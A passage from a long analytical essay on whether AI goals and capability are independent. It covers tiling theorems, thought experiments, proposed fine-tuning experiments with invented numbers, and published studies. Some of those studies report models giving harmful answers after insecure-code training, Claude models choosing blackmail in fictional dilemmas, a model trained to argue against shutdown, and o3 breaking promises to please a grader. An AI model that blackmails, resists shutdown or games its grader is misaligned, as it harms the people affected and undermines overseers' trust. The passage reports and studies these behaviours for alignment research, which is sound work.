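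The proof works for any utility function that is "fair", meaning that its expected value depends only on the agent's outward behavior. This assumption fails if someone punishes agents for not changing their internal workings, or if the agent's goal is about its own internal workings.

Demski and colleagues admit that the theorem is too easy, because an agent that has already chosen every future action doesn't need to trust its later self. They also prove a theorem about an agent that makes each choice separately and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This second theorem comes closer to real trust but needs stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also either accurately judge or overestimate the value of its later choice without knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare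 this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

Neither theorem covers agents with realistic limits on their computing power. The 2025 paper ends with conjectures about how to include them. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a later paper, "Communication & Trust", as an incremental improvement. In the later paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, whereas the earlier paper treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works.

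*Tiling Without Omniscience* extends the harder theorem to agents that don't know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Such an agent might sometimes mistakenly want to modify itself, but the average size of this preference shrinks towards zero as it learns. The argument needs further assumptions, such as that the agent's choices in different situations are independent, or that its policy meets a condition on how those choices fit together.

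Arbital's page says that work on tiling gives "no hint" that orthogonality is false, because all the designs leave the utility function open. This is weaker support than it sounds, since the researchers were looking for such designs. A better test is whether any assumption in the proofs is easier to meet for some goals than for others. Demski suspects that current methods suit AIs whose values are "entirely pinned down", and wants to extend them to people who are unsure of their own values. So stability may be harder to prove for human values than for the goal of making paperclips, though that wouldn't show that human values were less stable.

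### What a refutation would have to prove

One possible refutation concerns goals about an agent's own sensory input. According to Arbital, Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some tractable goals can be stable in powerful agents with limited computing power. Human-friendly goals might not be among them.

The reason would be that such an agent retrains parts of itself and needs a way to grade them. If it wants a high reading on a camera, it can grade a part by looking at the reading. If it wants real paperclips, it has to estimate how many there are, perhaps using the parts it is retraining. A part could then get a good grade by inflating the estimate. *Tiling Without Omniscience* avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can observe its rewards and learn the true value of its actions from them. This assumption seems easier to satisfy for camera readings than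 for paperclips in another galaxy.

It wouldn't be enough for mathematicians to prove that camera-watchers are stable and fail to prove the same about paperclip maximizers, because somebody might find the missing proof later. To refute the strong thesis, they would have to prove that:

- some agent with a sensory goal can stay stable and efficient;
- somebody can hire it to make paperclips;
- no agent with paperclips as its final goal can do the job at nearly as low a cost.

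A result about planning time, rather than stability, could also refute the thesis. Suppose that a hired agent can plan the deliveries for *n* shops in *n*² steps, but that every agent that wants good deliveries for their own sake needs at least *n*³. With 1,000 shops, the hired agent would need a million steps and the others at least a billion. The ratio grows with the number of shops, so no fixed allowance for inefficiency would save the thesis.

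The hard part would be proving the lower bound of *n*³, because it has to cover every possible program, including machines that engineers make by removing the planner from a hired agent and connecting that planner directly to action. The proof would have to show why this change always makes the planner slower.

Mathematicians would also need a precise definition of having a final goal, and their choice of definition could decide the result. Armstrong points out that if an agent's goal is just a utility function that its builders write into it, the orthogonality thesis is trivially true, because they could write in a different one. But if every agent has to be built like AIXI, none can have diamonds as its goal. So both sides would have to accept the definition before anyone knew what it implied.

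### Agents that change their goals on purpose

Miller and colleagues' 2020 counterexamples are agents that deliberately change their final goals. This can make sense if an agent cares how others treat it, those others can at least partly observe its goal, and it expects the change to serve its current goal.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, giving her the reward would only use up resources it could make into paperclips, so it would break its promise. Alice foresees this and isn't nice. But if the maximizer visibly rewrites itself to hate breaking promises, she can trust it, and it may get more paperclips. In a stranger example, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies later rewrites itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips.

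Miller and colleagues think the full thesis applies to an agent far more powerful than any other. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would probably change its goal somewhat. If many equally matched agents were struggling to survive, almost all of them might end up with nearly the same goal. More intelligent agents would better understand the advantages of changing their goals, so their goals would depend partly on their intelligence.

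None of this contradicts the weak thesis, and Miller and colleagues don't dispute that an AI could want only paperclips. Whether it contradicts the strong thesis depends on how a hired agent would do in the same situation. Alice may have just as little reason to trust an agent that wants only money. But she would trust an agent that cares about keeping its word, so if one were for hire, it would make more paperclips than the paperclip maximizer.

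The paperclip maximizer is then at a disadvantage because of its goal, but it doesn't need more computing power to solve the same problem with the same resources. The thesis therefore survives as a claim about the difficulty of thinking. But Yudkowsky also restates it by comparing an agent with someone paid to pursue the same goal, and claims that the agent can be "at least that good at achieving" that goal. That restatement would be false in this environment. To keep it, a defender would have to add that nobody treats agents differently because of their goals, which would be a definite exclusive hedge, much like the fairness assumption in the tiling theorems.

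The paperclip maximizer might also be able to win Alice's trust without changing its goal. If it were updateless, it would keep its promise because a policy of keeping such promises leads to more paperclips. Alice would need to see how it makes decisions, but in these examples she can already see its goal. Miller and colleagues say that the choice of decision theory is probably relevant to some of their cases, but they don't pursue it. Their counterexamples are therefore stronger for agents that can't commit themselves than for all possible agents.

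### What a denier must believe

Armstrong tries to show how much a critic has to accept. He argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must think there is some goal *G* for which all the following are true:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal *G* can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal *G* and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years to try.
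4. A human society with plenty of resources could not achieve *G* itself, however motivated it was.
5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue *G*.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", and they are if "efficient" just means "highly capable". But then someone can reject all seven and still deny the strong thesis. For example, they might think a highly capable paperclip maximizer is possible but will always need 20% more computing power than the best hired agent.

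Suppose instead that "efficient" means "within 5% of the best hired agent". The first item is then close to a denial of the strong thesis, and it implies items 2, 3, 6 and 7. But those items no longer seem extraordinary, because it would not be shocking if no training method could bring a paperclip maximizer within 5% of its best rival.

Armstrong thinks the fourth item conflicts most obviously with what we know about human nature. But his footnote to the third item allows a society's motivation to be a threat from some powerful being. A society that makes paperclips because of a threat is in effect a hired agent. Someone who denies the strong thesis needs hired agents to be able to achieve the goal, since otherwise the goal is intractable and the thesis doesn't cover it. So if the fourth item covers threats, this critic must reject it. The list is an argument against people who deny the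 weak thesis, but it doesn't test the strong one.

Armstrong gives a similar list for superintelligent AIs that people might build. It includes the claims that nobody can build a general-purpose planner and that a superintelligence can always trick its overseers. Long lists like these can make a position look less likely than it is. If seven claims were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be less than 1%. But if they all followed from a single hypothesis that had a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be at least 10%.

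A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested such a hypothesis, in which an AI might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and the same ability might lead it to adopt some particular goal. For example, a very good philosopher might dislike arbitrary goals and decide that all goals are arbitrary except pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The commenter thought this would explain many items on the list, and that the rest were not very unlikely anyway.

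If the hypothesis were true, agents with the favoured goal could become more intelligent than any paperclip maximizer. Somebody could then hire one of these agents to make paperclips, and the strong thesis would be false. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should lead to one goal, any more than mathematical ability does. Another commenter asked how avoiding arbitrary goals would help an agent achieve the goal it already had. To turn the hypothesis into a theorem, its supporters would have to define philosophical ability without mentioning the favoured goal, and prove that no agent could have that ability without having the goal.

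## Experiments that give the same model different goals

Nobody has proved a theorem that refutes the strong thesis, but engineers can already train goals, or something like them, into AI systems and measure how this affects the systems' abilities. Most of these experiments use language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. You can give such a model a goal by stating it in the prompt, the text the model works from, or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

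A model instructed to make paperclips is much like an agent hired to make them, and a model fine-tuned to value paperclips represents an agent that wants them for their own sake. If the strong thesis is true and fine-tuning is a good way to build such an agent, the fine-tuned model should make at least as many paperclips as the instructed one.

### A test with invented numbers

Researchers could compare the two as follows:

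1. Choose some goals, such as making paperclips, printing stamps, providing clean water and following instructions.
2. Take many identical copies of one model and assign each a goal at random.
3. Fine-tune each copy to value its goal, using the same method, the same number of examples and the same computing time.
4. Tell the copies that value following instructions to pursue each of the other goals in turn.
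5. Give every copy the same tools and computing budget, and count how much it achieves.

Following instructions is on the list of goals because fine-tuning can damage a model no matter what it teaches. If the instructed copies had no extra training, researchers might mistake this damage for harm caused by having a goal.

The numbers below are invented. They show how many of 1,000 jobs each kind of copy completes.

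| Goal | Instructed, no extra training | Instructed, matched training | Trained to value the goal | Shortfall against matched copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 800 | 760 | 752 | 1% |
| Stamps | 600 | 570 | 564 | 1% |
| Clean water | 500 | 475 | 380 | 20% |

All the copies trained to value a goal score at least 6% lower than the copies with no extra training. That exceeds the 5% allowance for all three goals, but fine-tuning alone lowers the instructed copies' scores by 5%, so only the result for clean water is evidence against the thesis. The lower scores for clean water in the other columns show only that the goal is harder.

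The jobs must also serve each copy's intended goal. An agent that wants only paperclips has a reason to do its best in a wire factory, but it may not care how well it does on a history exam.

Researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap would count. They might agree that a goal fails the test if the whole 95% confidence interval for its shortfall is above 5%. Suppose that copies with the same goal typically differ by 4 percentage points because of chance in training. With ten copies of each kind, the interval extends nearly 4 points either way, so the measured shortfall would have to be about 9%. If researchers tested 40 goals whose true shortfalls were all exactly 5%, about one would still fail by chance, so they should repeat any failed test with new copies.

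### Switching goals and building for a goal

Language models can switch goals to some extent. The same model might plan a paperclip factory for one user and a stamp auction for the next. This is the runtime orthogonality that Millidge discusses in *Orthogonality is expensive*. The strong thesis requires only orthogonality in design, so a copy trained to value one goal needn't be able to pursue any other. If copies instructed to pursue a goal do worse than copies trained to value it, their flexibility may be the reason. Only a shortfall in the trained copies would threaten the thesis.

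The instructed copies may also set too low a standard for some goals. One commenter on Millidge's essay suggested that language models are good at pursuing any goal a human might plausibly have, because their training makes those goals plausible. A model told to keep every door on Earth exactly half open might plan badly, and a copy trained to want this could then match the instructed copy without being efficient.

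Fine-tuning also happens late in a model's development. A copy fine-tuned to value paperclips has already learned whatever the original model knew about stamps. Even if this copy falls behind, a model trained to value paperclips from the beginning might not. Testing that would be far more expensive, because researchers would have to train every model from scratch.

### Models trained on bad answers

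*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Betley's team also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code presented as educational material. Neither group showed the effect. The educational examples are a useful control because they also taught the model to write insecure code, but for a harmless purpose.

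Most researchers who train unusual behaviour into models don't report its effect on general ability. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reviewed eleven earlier projects and found that only four, including Betley's, reported a test of general knowledge.

In a larger experiment, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and flattery. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control copies on good answers to the same prompts, using the same settings. They then tested the copies on science knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. On average, the copies trained on bad answers lost 1.36 percentage points and the controls gained 0.14, a difference of 1.5 points.

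Two models account for all of the average loss. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9, while the other six gained about 0.3 points on average. If bad behaviour inevitably reduced performance, it would be odd for most of the models to avoid a loss.

However, these tests could miss some kinds of damage. Qwen3-8B's ability score rose by a point, but the share of its answers that made sense fell by 26.5 points. The tests could also exaggerate the damage. Copies trained on incorrect legal advice did 10.6 points worse on science questions, perhaps because they had learned to give wrong answers rather than because they knew less.

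A model may also keep its abilities because the training hardly changed it. Qwen3.8-27B lost no ability, but its rate of misaligned answers rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method left much of this model's unusual architecture untouched. The model doesn't seem to have acquired a new goal, so this result is not evidence that a model can acquire one without losing ability.

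The experiment has other limits as a test of the thesis. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't separate the effect of a dataset from random variation in training. Their controls gave good answers, but testing the thesis requires a comparison with a model that gives bad answers because someone told it to.

Other researchers have trained models to have more benign preferences with little apparent loss of ability. *Bioalignment* (2026) reports an attempt to make two small models more favourable towards biological systems. Across five standard tests, the Llama model lost 0.4 points on average and the Qwen model gained 0.3, with a largest single loss of 2.4 points. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a model trained on 2,700 documents about compassion for animals did no worse on the one ability test its developers ran. These preferences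 are closer to the goals in the thesis than bad legal advice is, but a model can favour biology without having it as a final goal.

### Models trained to be safe

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can reduce its abilities much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They fine-tuned one model, s1.1-32B, separately on two sets of 1,000 refusals each. The reasoning in the DirectRefusal set is always the single line "I should not answer this question!", while the reasoning in the SafeChain set is long and varied.

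| Version of s1.1-32B | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to reason at length, scored 40.8%. DirectRefusal therefore lowered the model's score by more than the reasoning training had raised it.

The loss was more than four times as large with DirectRefusal as with SafeChain, so it may not show that safety itself makes a model worse at thinking, or that some final goals therefore impair thinking more than others. But DirectRefusal also prevented more harmful answers, so it might seem that the larger loss simply came from more safety.

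Another of Huang and colleagues' results counts against this explanation. When they trained a model called LIMO32B on SafeChain, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%. Greater safety can't have caused that loss, because the model's rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues compared their models only with the versions before safety training. To separate the loss caused by safety from the damage done by fine-tuning, they would also have needed a copy trained on 1,000 harmless examples in the same format. A test of the strong thesis would need another copy that refuses only because of instructions in its prompt.

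*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the whole drop in reasoning performance after safety training. This is like attributing to each goal in the invented table the 5% that every copy loses through fine-tuning. The paper also proposes a training method intended to make models safer without the drop. If such methods work, a model can value safety without losing reasoning performance.

### The same behaviour from different training

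Wang and colleagues directly tested how much the training method matters. They took 80 small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. In a test of conversation, these models scored only 85.7% as high as the original model. Wang and colleagues then taught the same rules to new copies of the original model, using pairs of better and worse answers. The new copies did significantly better in conversation, mathematical reasoning style and general knowledge.

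With an allowance of 5%, the older copies would have seemed to show that such a rule causes a large loss. But much of that loss came from how the researchers had taught the rule.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that it also matters who writes the examples. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to care about animal welfare or to argue against being shut down. For each trait, they began with the same set of answers and had either GPT-4.1 or the small model itself rewrite them. The model kept more of its ability to answer hard science questions when it trained on its own rewrites. But GPT-4.1's rewrites gave it a stronger version of the trait.

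Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the small model, preserved the small model's ability about as well as its own rewrites did, so GPT-4.1's skill doesn't seem to have caused the damage. De la Fuente and Conmy conclude that a model loses less ability when the examples resemble what it would have written. Huang and colleagues suspected something similar, because SafeChain did little damage to a model related to the one that had written its examples.

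Differences in the quality of training examples can distort any comparison of goals. A language model can probably write natural examples about caring for animals more easily than about wanting every door half open. If the model trained to want half-open doors then does worse, the cause may be its strange training examples rather than its goal. Using the same method for every goal doesn't remove this problem, because the method may suit some goals better than others. Researchers should therefore try several methods for each goal and use the best result, since the thesis requires only one good design for each goal.

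They should also compare copies that hold their goals equally strongly. Wang and colleagues describe a way to adjust this. A model's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. If *W*₀ is the list before fine-tuning and *W*₁ is the list afterwards, researchers can make a blend:

*W* = (1 − *q*) · *W*₀ + *q* · *W*₁.

Setting *q* to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. Researchers can try values in between to see how much ability a model loses as the new behaviour becomes stronger. They can then compare two training methods at the same strength.

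### Whether the model has the goal

A model's behaviour in one kind of situation may reveal little about its goals. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the rate of such actions only from 22% to 15%.

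They then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to be open and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new ones. After training on the new transcripts, Claude took the harmful actions only about 3% of the time.

Another dataset had only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) and consisted of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. Training on it reduced the harmful actions as much as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts that closely resembled the test, and the model also did better in a broader check of its behaviour. So two models can do equally well in one test and behave differently elsewhere. A model that always makes paperclips in a simulated factory might pursue a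 different goal outside it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closer to giving copies of one model different goals. They told OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of its users, OpenAI's leadership or the automatic grader that scores its work. They kept the runs in which the model did what the chosen party preferred, and removed the instruction from those runs. The model also rewrote its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each party's set of runs.

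This procedure produces both kinds of model needed to test the thesis, one told to please the grader and one trained to want to please it. Researchers would only have to give both models the same tasks to compare their abilities. Højmark and colleagues were studying the models' preferences, so they discarded runs with garbled text or no valid solution. A test of ability would have to count those runs as failures.

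They also developed a way to check a model's goal. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader liked one style of code and users liked another, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. If the model's goal is to please the grader, the two copies should write in opposite styles. For the model trained to please the grader, the copies' rates of using one style differed by 81 percentage points on short programming tasks. The model trained to please users did less well, still slightly favouring the grader's preferred style in three of the four sets of tasks.

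Højmark and colleagues used the same method on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that rewarded task success and included no safety training. The late version broke a promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. An AI that keeps its promises may therefore be doing so to get a good grade.

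Researchers could use this method to check a supposed paperclip maximizer by training one copy to believe that the grader rewards paperclips and another to believe that it rewards stamps. If the second copy switched to stamps, the original probably made paperclips to get a high grade, as a hired agent would. If the second copy kept making paperclips, the result would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so the copy might simply not have absorbed the documents.

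Even a model that passes this check may have only a superficial goal. Højmark and colleagues think their fine-tuning probably taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. De la Fuente and Conmy found that later harmless training could erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. Training imposed from outside might erase a real final goal too, but a change that 200 examples can undo may be more like a habit than a goal.

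### A cost that grows with ability

A small loss in a single model could easily be blamed on its training, but that explanation would be harder to defend if the loss affected only some goals, grew as models became more capable and was absent when a model pursued the same goals on instruction. The following invented shortfalls, again measured against instructed copies with matched training, illustrate this pattern.

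| Goal | Weak model | Stronger model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Stamps | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Clean water | 2% | 8% | 20% |

A defender of the thesis couldn't say that providing clean water is harder for the strongest model, because the instructed copies of that model do the same jobs. General damage from fine-tuning wouldn't explain the shortfall either, since the copies trained to value paperclips and stamps lose almost nothing. If the trend continued, the shortfall would exceed any reasonable fixed allowance for inefficiency.

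The defender could still reply that a more capable model might be better at recognizing tests and pretending to have the goal its trainers want. The strongest copies might then fall behind because they care less about clean water, not because caring about it makes them less able. Researchers would have to recheck the copies' goals at each level of ability. They would also need to vary the training method, in case the examples about clean water suited the stronger models less.

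If the pattern remained, the defender could still blame the architecture, since most language models are built in broadly similar ways. But if the same goals also became harder to instill in models with little in common, researchers would have good evidence against the thesis, though not a proof.

Domingues and colleagues' results don't show this pattern. After training on bad answers, Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, but the larger Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gained 1.0 and 0.6 points. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model they tested, lost 1.7. But their experiment didn't include copies instructed to give bad answers, and their largest models are much weaker than the best current ones, so they could have missed a loss that appears only in more capable agents.

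## Evidence about which goals arise, and whether it bears on the thesis

How often a goal arises in AI systems may reflect what developers want rather than how hard it is to build a capable system with that goal. Most scissors in shops, for example, are right-handed because more customers want them, though left-handed scissors are no harder to make. The frequency of different goals is therefore weak evidence about the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that pursuing a goal adds no difficulty to creating an intelligent agent beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. Evidence that agents with one goal work less well than otherwise similar agents with an equally difficult goal would bear on the thesis more directly.

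Claims about the goals of AI systems differ in a similar way:

- possibility: some capable agent could have this goal;
- cost: an agent with this goal would need more resources than a hired one to do the same job;
- likelihood: training or competition will tend to produce agents with this goal.

The weak orthogonality thesis is about whether an intelligent agent could have a given goal, and the strong one is about how much extra difficulty that goal would add to creating the agent. But much of the evidence that critics offer is about which goals are likely to arise.

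### The argument from selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* distinguishes "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is a possible mind, from "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary goals could plausibly survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. The essay accepts logical orthogonality entirely and rejects empirical orthogonality, though without expecting intelligent machines to be kind.

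The essay takes its prediction about which goals will arise from the philosopher Nick Land. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to survive, gather resources and become more capable. Land thinks that selection turns these means into ends. Intelligence helps in every environment, whereas a trait like a claw helps only in some, so agents that value intelligence for its own sake should eventually win. The essay offers human history as weak evidence that goals grow along with intelligence, since an urge to explore the next valley somehow became a wish to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

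All of this is about likelihood. But the essay also claims that keeping a narrow goal is expensive, because a very capable paperclip maximizer would have to:

1. learn enough science and strategy to compete;
2. keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the world changes;
3. go on valuing paperclips after learning that an accident of training made it do so;
4. resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable;
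5. defend itself against rivals that directly pursue general capability.

Whether these burdens count against the strong thesis depends on whether other agents bear them too. Suppose an agent wants only to become more intelligent, and somebody gives it computing power for each paperclip it makes. Like a paperclip maximizer, it has to learn science, deal with rivals and know what counts as a paperclip, or it won't get the computing power. So the first, second and fifth burdens fall on both agents. The third and fourth might fall more heavily on the paperclip maximizer, if reflection pulls agents towards valuing intelligence.

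In an invented example, the hired agent and the paperclip maximizer each spend 90 hours planning and 8 hours working out what "paperclip" means in terms of the latest physics. The hired agent spends 2 hours protecting its final goal, while the paperclip maximizer spends 13. The totals are 100 and 111 hours, so the paperclip maximizer fails a test that allows a 5% loss. The translation work that the essay emphasizes doesn't contribute to the gap, because both agents spend the same 8 hours on it.

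The essay considers the reply that a paperclip maximizer can do science and hoard computing power "for now" without valuing either for its own sake. It answers that this doesn't settle which motives will survive reflection and unforeseen events. That may be right, but it shifts the argument from how much difficulty a goal adds back to how likely the goal is.

### What readers objected to

Several commenters on the essay thought it attacked a view that nobody held. One said that both forms of the thesis are about what someone who deeply understood intelligence could build from scratch, and that of course competition makes some goals more likely than others. He wasn't sure whether the strong thesis was true, and offered the tricky goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. Although the goal is short, the false belief could spoil the agent's arithmetic. But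 an agent hired to do this would have the same trouble, because it would have to hold the same belief.

Another commenter denied that defenders of orthogonality think agents can easily keep their goals. People who worry about AI usually say that making a machine keep its goal while it learns and rewrites itself is very hard. The essay's author asked why this difficulty should disappear when the goal is bad. The strong thesis allows the difficulty to remain enormous, as long as it is no greater for an agent that wants paperclips than for the best agent hired to make them.

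A commenter objected separately to the third burden on the list, pointing out that people know their values are by-products of evolution and still care about their children and friends. The commenter said the essay gives reasons why agents with awkward goals might lose a competition, but none for why an agent would drop a goal on learning where it came from.

Readers also disagreed about how much new knowledge changes existing goals. One observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics, although it overturns their understanding of matter. Another replied that people who stop believing in God may change their goals a great deal. A defender of the thesis can accept both examples. They show that learning can change goals but doesn't have to, and the thesis requires only one suitable design for each goal.

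The claim in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* that intelligence wins is open to doubt. One commenter gives the example of ants, which are extremely successful without being clever. If small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful tricks from each other, huge numbers of simple agents might defeat a few brilliant ones. Thinking also uses energy, so competition may remove any intelligence that uses more energy than it brings in. Others replied that intelligence also helps obtain energy, and that ants aren't competing with people to run the planet. Either way, the ant example doesn't show whether a brilliant paperclip maximizer is less efficient than an equally brilliant hired agent.

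The author finds one objection especially serious, which is that an agent with a foolish goal might need to win only once if it could then stop any rival from arising. The author answers that staying in control would still take a great deal of intelligence, since the winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. In the comments, the author compares such a winner to the British Empire, which was highly inventive at its height and later fell apart. But this argument shows at most that the winner needs intelligence, not that it must value intelligence for its own sake.

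### Five findings that would change the author's mind

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists five findings that would count against its own view. The table shows how each would bear on the strong thesis.

| Finding | Mainly about | Bearing on the strong thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts | Likelihood | Supports it if they also keep up with hired agents |
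| Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards gaining more options | Likelihood | Shows that these goals can be stable, though perhaps not cheaply |
| Agents with narrow targets regularly beat agents that optimize for intelligence | Likelihood, and perhaps cost | Supports it if both had the same job and resources |
| Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs | Likelihood | Removes one reason to expect a cost |
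| One dominant agent fixes a narrow goal in place before selection can act | Likelihood | Little, since it may have won through a head start |

The author says that the fifth finding would make their view less comforting, even if it remained true in the long run.

The opposite findings would support the essay more than they would weaken the strong thesis, because they might hold only for the designs people had tried.

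### Goals that change with intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also draws on the AI theorist Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, according to which intelligence and goals are neither orthogonal nor "diagonal". If they were diagonal, all agents would converge on the same final goal as they became more intelligent. Taylor thinks intelligence changes an agent's goals without settling them completely, and that agents don't divide neatly into a part that holds beliefs and a part that holds values. She guesses that the true angle is about 3 degrees from diagonal, but admits it is unclear what that number would measure.

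Taylor takes the strong thesis to imply that an agent's program is about as long as the program for its intelligence and a description of its goal combined. This differs slightly from the claim about hired agents, because a longer program doesn't necessarily run more slowly.

One of her arguments is that quite different beliefs and values can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a machine must choose a site for a paperclip factory beside a river that has a 50% chance of flooding. The northern site will make 6 million paperclips if the river floods and none otherwise. The southern site will make 4 million if the river doesn't flood and none otherwise. A machine that values all paperclips equally expects 3 million from the north and 2 million from the south, so it builds in the north.

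A second machine thinks a flood is twice as likely as no flood, but cares half as much about paperclips made during floods. Its scores, in millions, are

north: 2/3 × 3 = 2; south: 1/3 × 4 ≈ 1.33.

Both of the second machine's scores are two-thirds of the first machine's, so it also builds in the north. The two machines would agree about any other pair of sites, because the difference in their values exactly cancels the difference in their beliefs.

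Taylor reasons that beliefs change with intelligence, so if you can shift content between beliefs and values like this, values probably change too. She considers this weaker than her argument that agents of limited intelligence can't have the beliefs and preferences that textbook decision theory assumes. The example shows that researchers can't always identify a final goal from an agent's choices, which makes the strong thesis harder to test. But it gives no reason to think that either machine needs more computing power than the other.

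Taylor's argument about changing concepts is closer to a claim about how much work it takes to pursue a goal. People usually define a goal in terms of things they believe exist, and more intelligent agents will revise those beliefs. Taylor knows of no satisfactory method for translating an old goal into new concepts, and thinks paperclips may seem less and less natural to a mind that understands physics deeply. If translation took a growing share of an agent's time, and an agent hired to pursue the same goal could avoid it, the strong thesis would be false. But Taylor also discusses Yudkowsky's aliens, and expects that people working for them would eventually have to decide what counts as a paperclip too.

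*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that language models absorb human values and knowledge from the same text, and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. An intelligence whose values were separate from its knowledge would face the frame problem, which is that an action has far too many possible consequences to check. Even a product judged pass or fail on 24 criteria, such as safety, price and elegance, has about 17 million possible combinations of results.

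This would be a goal-specific difficulty if an agent had to share human values, and not merely know about them, to see what matters. That seems doubtful, since a burglar can learn a lot from a locksmith's handbook without sharing the locksmith's respect for property. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer could use everything it learned from human writing about which facts matter for running a factory.

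### Preferences that converge and goals that drift

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for values in language models by asking each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then giving the outcomes the scores that best explained its choices. The scores explained the choices of more capable models better, and were also more similar among more capable models.

Capable models may converge on similar preferences because they learn from much the same text and companies train them in similar ways, rather than because intelligence leads to particular goals. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, so its original preferences could be changed. Their findings on convergence concern which preferences are likely to arise, but they did not test whether models with unusual preferences were worse at anything.

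In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents keep their goals over time. They gave agents a goal in the prompt, then put them in situations that pushed them towards a competing one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the text.

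These agents were following instructions, as hired agents do, so their drift is little evidence about agents that value a goal for its own sake. The experiment is evidence about how likely an instructed goal is to last. It would be evidence about whether valuing a goal adds difficulty beyond the task itself only if some goals drifted more than others in agents that valued them for their own sake, and if preventing the drift used up resources that a hired agent could spend on the task.

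### How training selects traits

Training can strengthen a habit for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

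A simple case shows what such a measurement involves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If an answer always shows a trait to the same degree, one step of training changes the average level of the trait, *T*, by

*T*(after) − *T*(before) = Cov(*w*, *s*).

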